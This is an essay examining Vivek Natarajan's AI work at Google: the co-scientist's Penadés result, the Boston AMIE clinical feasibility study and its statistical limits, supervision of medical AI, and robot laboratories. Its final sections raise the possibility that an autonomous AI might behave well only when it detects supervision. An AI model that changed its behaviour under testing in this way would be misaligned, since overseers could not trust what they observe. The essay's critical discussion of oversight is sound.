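The achievement is real but smaller than the headlines suggest. PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (2025) and many others compared the system's two days with the team's decade, but that decade included the experiments that showed the answer was correct and the 2023 paper that the system relied on. *Conjecture Machines* says that getting the insight earlier would have saved Penadés years. It might have saved some, but without the 2023 paper the system would have had a much harder question.

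Natarajan described the goal as getting AI to "uncover new original things", and said that doing so reliably would be something like the holy grail of the field. The Penadés result shows that the co-scientist can combine published findings into a correct idea that nobody has published, and can rank it first. Plenty of good human science works this way too. But the result covers only one question, and the researchers chose it knowing that the answer existed. The hypothesis that Penadés's lab hadn't thought of is a better test, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

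### His forecasts

When Natarajan spoke to Labenz in April 2025, close to 100 scientists were working with the co-scientist. He planned to add more in batches and fix the system's weak points after each batch. He said that, optimistically, "millions of scientists" would have access by the end of the year.

He was too optimistic. Google DeepMind did not announce access for individual researchers until 19 May 2026, through a tool named Hypothesis Generation. Even then, people had to register their interest and wait for a rollout "in the coming weeks". Some organisations, including the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and the US National Laboratories, had been trying a separate business version. He had expected the co-scientist to be easier to release than AMIE because it raised fewer regulatory questions, but he also worried about misuse of such a capable system.

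In the same interview, he also forecast that the next couple of years would be mostly an engineering challenge, with few fundamental unknowns. But *Conjecture Machines* describes two problems that sound like fundamental unknowns. Natarajan says there that he wants models with "epistemic humility", which can detect and report their own uncertainty. He points to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Google DeepMind concedes that nobody has solved this for open-ended scientific reasoning. The second problem is a tension between hypotheses that stay close to the literature and hypotheses that are new, which the essay says will take new ideas to resolve.

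The main worry in the essay is that generating ideas is getting easier while running experiments is not. An agent can propose a way to reverse the ageing of cells, but somebody still has to grow the cells to test it. If Natarajan gets his millions of users, laboratories will have far more hypotheses than they can test, and ranking them will matter even more than it does now.

At RAAIS in June 2026, he said the co-scientist's successes so far were in biology, where useful connections are hidden in a literature too large for any one person to read. He said chemistry was harder, and mathematics and physics harder still, because they reward following one line of thought deeply more than reading widely. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) has since reported some progress in chemistry. Connected to a semi-automated reactor, the co-scientist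 designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. The product had key structural similarities to MXenes.

His remark about mathematics applies at most to the co-scientist. *Conjecture Machines* reports that Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, had already solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week that February. Mathematics has an advantage over biology because a computer can check a proof as soon as a model has written it in a formal language, whereas Peltz had to grow thousands of organoids to find out whether the co-scientist was right.

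## What risks does he see, and how does he think these systems should reach people?

Wrong advice from AMIE could kill a patient, whereas a drug proposed by the AI co-scientist that doesn't work wastes a laboratory's time and money. In June 2024 Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that releasing such powerful systems responsibly was probably the biggest dilemma "that keeps me up at night these days".

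Part of the difficulty was that his own team's papers reported good news about what the models could do. He tried to add the warning that "capability does not mean reliability in the field." Stories about ChatGPT diagnosing conditions that doctors had missed went viral on Twitter, but he didn't expect anecdotes to convince a regulator.

Natarajan thinks medical AI should reach people roughly as a new drug does, with simulation as the laboratory stage and tests of safety before tests of benefit. He called the drug process painful and slow, and hoped AMIE's version would take much less than ten years, but he saw no way to skip it. He said shortcuts could set the field back "by several decades". He also said that "everything in healthcare moves at the speed of trust", so the careful route might be the quickest.

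He didn't think people had much trust in AI. His mother's main experience of it was the automated system that stopped her from reaching a human when she phoned an airline. He wasn't sure that people like her wanted an AI doctor, even a superhuman one.

Existing rules for medical software don't fit this plan well. In his second 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that regulators expect a program to do one task so they can measure how often it fails, but nobody can list everything a patient might say to a general system. He thought it reasonable to give such a system to doctors or the public in a controlled trial and see whether people were healthier after six months or a year.

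### The case for releasing it sooner

Labenz thinks this caution has a downside. In June 2024, he pointed out that people compare an AI doctor with the care they would get at Stanford, when many of the world's patients have no doctor. He argued that AMIE might already be the best care available to those patients. He asked when releasing it would become "almost a moral requirement", and couldn't imagine getting through 2027 without reaching that point.

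He had raised a version of this a year earlier, suggesting that Google might release a medical chatbot in Natarajan's hometown before the United States. Natarajan had no firm answer then. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI would move quickly into low-risk paperwork and then, after proper studies, into settings where an expert could step in. He said direct use by the public "could go anywhere".

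By 2024 he was firmer, saying it would be unethical to "dump" untested technology on poor countries. He understands the need, because he comes from such a place and has said that many people he knew there never saw a doctor.

Natarajan is right that an AI doctor can be worse than nothing. A sick person with no doctor can still walk to a distant hospital, but a chatbot that wrongly reassures them may keep them at home. In the Oxford-led study, people with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one, which suggests the worry is realistic.

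But his drug comparison doesn't settle the matter, because regulators let some dying patients with no alternative take unapproved drugs. Natarajan said in 2023 that people were surely already asking GPT-4 for medical advice, so "the genie is kind of already out of the bottle." If so, many people who can't use AMIE will use a general chatbot that nobody has tested on patients like them. This seems to me the best argument for moving faster, and he hasn't really answered it.

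He also concedes that testing a system safely requires a doctor who can step in when it gets something wrong, and that the places that most need an AI doctor have the fewest doctors to spare. His team therefore began with well-resourced hospitals in rich countries.

### The Boston study

Real patients first used AMIE in a study at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between April and November 2025. Natarajan was one of the study's leaders, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary.

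A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop it if any of four things happened:

- someone seemed in immediate danger of harm, whether the patient or another person
- the AI caused the patient significant distress
- the conversation could lead to clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

Afterwards the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

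Supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke to patients three times. They asked one about symptoms to rule out an emergency, clarified for another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. The first two cases concerned emergencies, where a missing supervisor would matter most.

Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output used the patient's records to settle on a final diagnosis. Two patients had missed their appointments, which left 98 cases. AMIE's first suggestion was right or very close in 56% of them. The correct diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% and among its first seven in 90%.

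These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on the judgement of a clinician who may have already read AMIE's list. AMIE was slightly more accurate in those cases, but the difference was not significant.

Other physicians then compared AMIE's work with that of the clinic's doctors without knowing whose was whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the treatment plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had a big advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical records as well as AMIE's transcript. AMIE did well with less information, but it didn't repeat its clear wins over doctors in simulation.

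### How much a hundred patients can show

The study shows that a clinic can run AMIE under close supervision, and that most patients who start a conversation will finish it. It is much weaker evidence that AMIE is safe. If one conversation in 100 needed to be stopped for safety, a study of 100 conversations would still have about a 37% chance of including no such conversations (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If the rate were one in 1,000, that chance would be about 90%. Natarajan wants to reach billions of people, and at the lower rate, even a million users with one conversation each would have about 1,000 dangerous conversations.

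The patients were also safer to treat than the general public. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Even so, two people raised one of these excluded concerns during the chat, because the reason on file for their visit wasn't what they wanted to discuss. An AI doctor open to everyone would often see such patients.

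Participants had to speak English as their primary language and have a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervision setup didn't work on phones. Natarajan hopes to reach people on phones, many of them in countries where English is not the main language. The Boston results therefore provide little evidence about these people, and even a much larger trial in the same clinic wouldn't change that.

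The results on trust were mixed. Air Street Press reports from his RAAIS talk that patients' trust in AI rose after the conversation. Patients did score higher on a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI, and the scores stayed up after they saw the doctor. But fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. These ratings were worse than those from actors in simulations, which is a problem if healthcare can adopt AI only as fast as people come to trust it.

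The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, and may have behaved differently as a result. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. The researchers expected little loss of quality, but a drug company couldn't change the molecule in the middle of a trial. If medical AI is to follow the same path as drugs, someone has to decide how much a model can change before its earlier results no longer apply.

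### Loosening the supervision

In its current form, AMIE takes more of doctors' time than it saves. One physician watched the whole conversation and another saw the patient as usual. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution in April 2025 that he planned to "dial down" the oversight if little went wrong, then add more clinics and give the system more to do.

Utah is loosening supervision in this way in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which the company Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. This approach is easier to defend for a short list of creams and gels than for AMIE, which has to diagnose the patient.

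One doctor could look after far more patients by supervising an AI system. Brodeur and colleagues describe an earlier, simulated version of AMIE that gathered the patient's history but sent its diagnoses and plan only to a supervising doctor. They also mention Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Neither system would help in a village with no doctor.

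Labenz suggested in 2024 that AMIE should also call for help when its confidence was low, and Natarajan said his team was working towards models that could report their own uncertainty. But in the Boston results, AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on, whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis, and didn't predict its accuracy. A supervisor who stepped in only when AMIE's confidence was low would miss many of its mistakes.

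According to a profile by Air Street Press (2026), a nationwide randomised study of AMIE is under way with Included Health, an American healthcare company. This next trial should at least show whether AMIE is beneficial.

### Does the AI doctor need more powerful models?

Labenz described himself in June 2024 as an "adoption accelerationist, hyperscaling pauser". He wanted people to use existing AI much more, while developers paused the training of far larger models until researchers better understood how to control them. He asked whether an AI doctor would still be possible if models never got better than Gemini 1.5.

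Natarajan thought it would, though it would take longer. He pointed to Waymo, whose driverless cars work without anything like general human intelligence. Waymo needed years of simulation, safety work and engineering, and he expected medicine to need the same. He said "that's fine" if progress in the underlying models stalled.

The later disease-management study partly supports him, since AMIE did very well there on Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the Waymo comparison leaves out that missed diagnoses are harder to detect than crashes, which are obvious at once, so engineers can count them and fix their causes. A missed diagnosis may stay hidden for months, and the Boston team had to wait eight weeks and read through medical records to find out how often AMIE was right.

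He named hallucination and rare cases as the main obstacles. Saab, his colleague on the programme, said hallucination kept him up at night and that better models might be needed to fix it. Natarajan was "very confident we will solve hallucinations", and thought better training of a model's reasoning, step by step, would help. AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation shows that the problem persisted in 2025, even with a much newer model.

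If his answer is right, a pause in training larger models would delay the AI doctor rather than prevent it, and supporters of a pause needn't choose between safety and healthcare. But he answered only the technical part of the question and never said whether developers should pause. He did agree warmly with Labenz's closing remarks, which included a plea to avoid an AI arms race with China.

### Fire, electricity and nuclear energy

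Asked how he felt about AI scientists that might outdo any human, Natarajan said that people can use every powerful technology for good or harm. He said society had eventually found ways to benefit from fire, the steam engine, electricity and nuclear energy, and he expected the same with AI. "I'm hopeful in humanity for sure," he said. When he made a similar argument in May 2023, he added that developers, policymakers, regulators and users would all have to work together, and he admitted that he didn't know how likely that was.

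I don't think the history supports much confidence. People learned to manage electricity and cars by making mistakes, often fatal ones, and correcting them over decades, which works only if the mistakes are small enough for society to survive. Nuclear technology is the least comforting of his examples, since it destroyed two cities and came close to causing a much larger war in 1962. Our survival so far is also weak evidence, because any surviving society would have the same record, however lucky it had been.

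AI also differs from fire and electricity in a deeper way, because a system that can act for itself might make plans and change its behaviour when someone is testing it. Even if we had a perfect record with tools that people operate, we would learn little from it about systems that pursue a goal on their own.

Natarajan's argument about medicine is much better than his argument about AI in general. He wants evidence about AMIE itself, starting with safety, before it is released to the public, and he wouldn't accept the success of earlier medical inventions as a substitute. It's hard to see why a more powerful system should be held to a lower standard.

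In 2023 he gave a more specific reason for optimism about his own work. He argued that a medical chatbot is easier to keep safe than a system that will talk about anything, because its job is limited. That argument was more convincing when his team was building specialised medical models. The AMIE that met patients in Boston had a narrow job, but it was a general Gemini model with broad abilities. It had no medical fine-tuning, and the team directed it through written instructions.

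### The expert in the loop and the robot laboratory

His main safeguard in science is an expert in the loop, a qualified person who checks or controls which experiments go ahead. For example, he told The Cognitive Revolution in June 2024 that his team was not trying to connect its system to a robotic laboratory, because it did not yet know enough to control such a setup safely. He expected that to change as researchers got better at it.

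Later, in December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced its first automated laboratory, due to open in the UK in 2026. The laboratory is meant to study new materials, with Gemini directing the robots and researchers overseeing the work. Fortune (2025) reported that the robots would make and analyse hundreds of materials a day. In an undated job advertisement, Google DeepMind says it "is establishing" the facility, and it doesn't seem to have announced an opening yet.

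That laboratory is for materials, and Natarajan was talking about biology and medicine. But the co-scientist has now moved in the same direction. It can plan experiments, operate laboratory equipment and write papers, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA co-chercheuse de Google DeepMind planifie désormais des expériences* (2026), a French summary of a report in The Decoder.

Google has also let AI agents run biological experiments. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a system that designs molecules, tests them with liquid-handling robots and uses the results to plan the next round. Before a robot moves, software checks a virtual copy of the workbench for problems such as collisions or wrong containers. In one round the agents identified what looked like a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that it didn't really recognise its target. The agents changed their design rules and did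 better the next time. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robots.

So Google has kept the expert in the loop but removed the separation between the AI and the equipment that Natarajan described in 2024. The new checks deal well with lab accidents, but they don't cover whether an experiment is a good idea or whether somebody could use its product as a weapon. Scientists still have to judge that, and they will have less time for each decision as the robots get faster. Natarajan doesn't appear to have explained publicly what researchers learned about control between 2024 and 2026 that made removing the separation safe enough.

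Natarajan may also be willing to give the AI more of the scientist's role. In April 2025 Labenz suggested letting the co-scientist search the internet for its own research questions and then try to answer them. Natarajan said asking the right question would be the most important advance, and offered to try it.

Nearly all the dangers he discusses are mistakes by the AI or deliberate misuse by people. He has said little or nothing in public about the danger of a capable system pursuing goals its developers never intended. He doesn't appear to have discussed whether such a system might behave well only when it detects that people are supervising it, as they supervised AMIE in Boston. He also hasn't said how an expert could check the work of an AI that understands the subject better than the expert does, although he hopes to build one.
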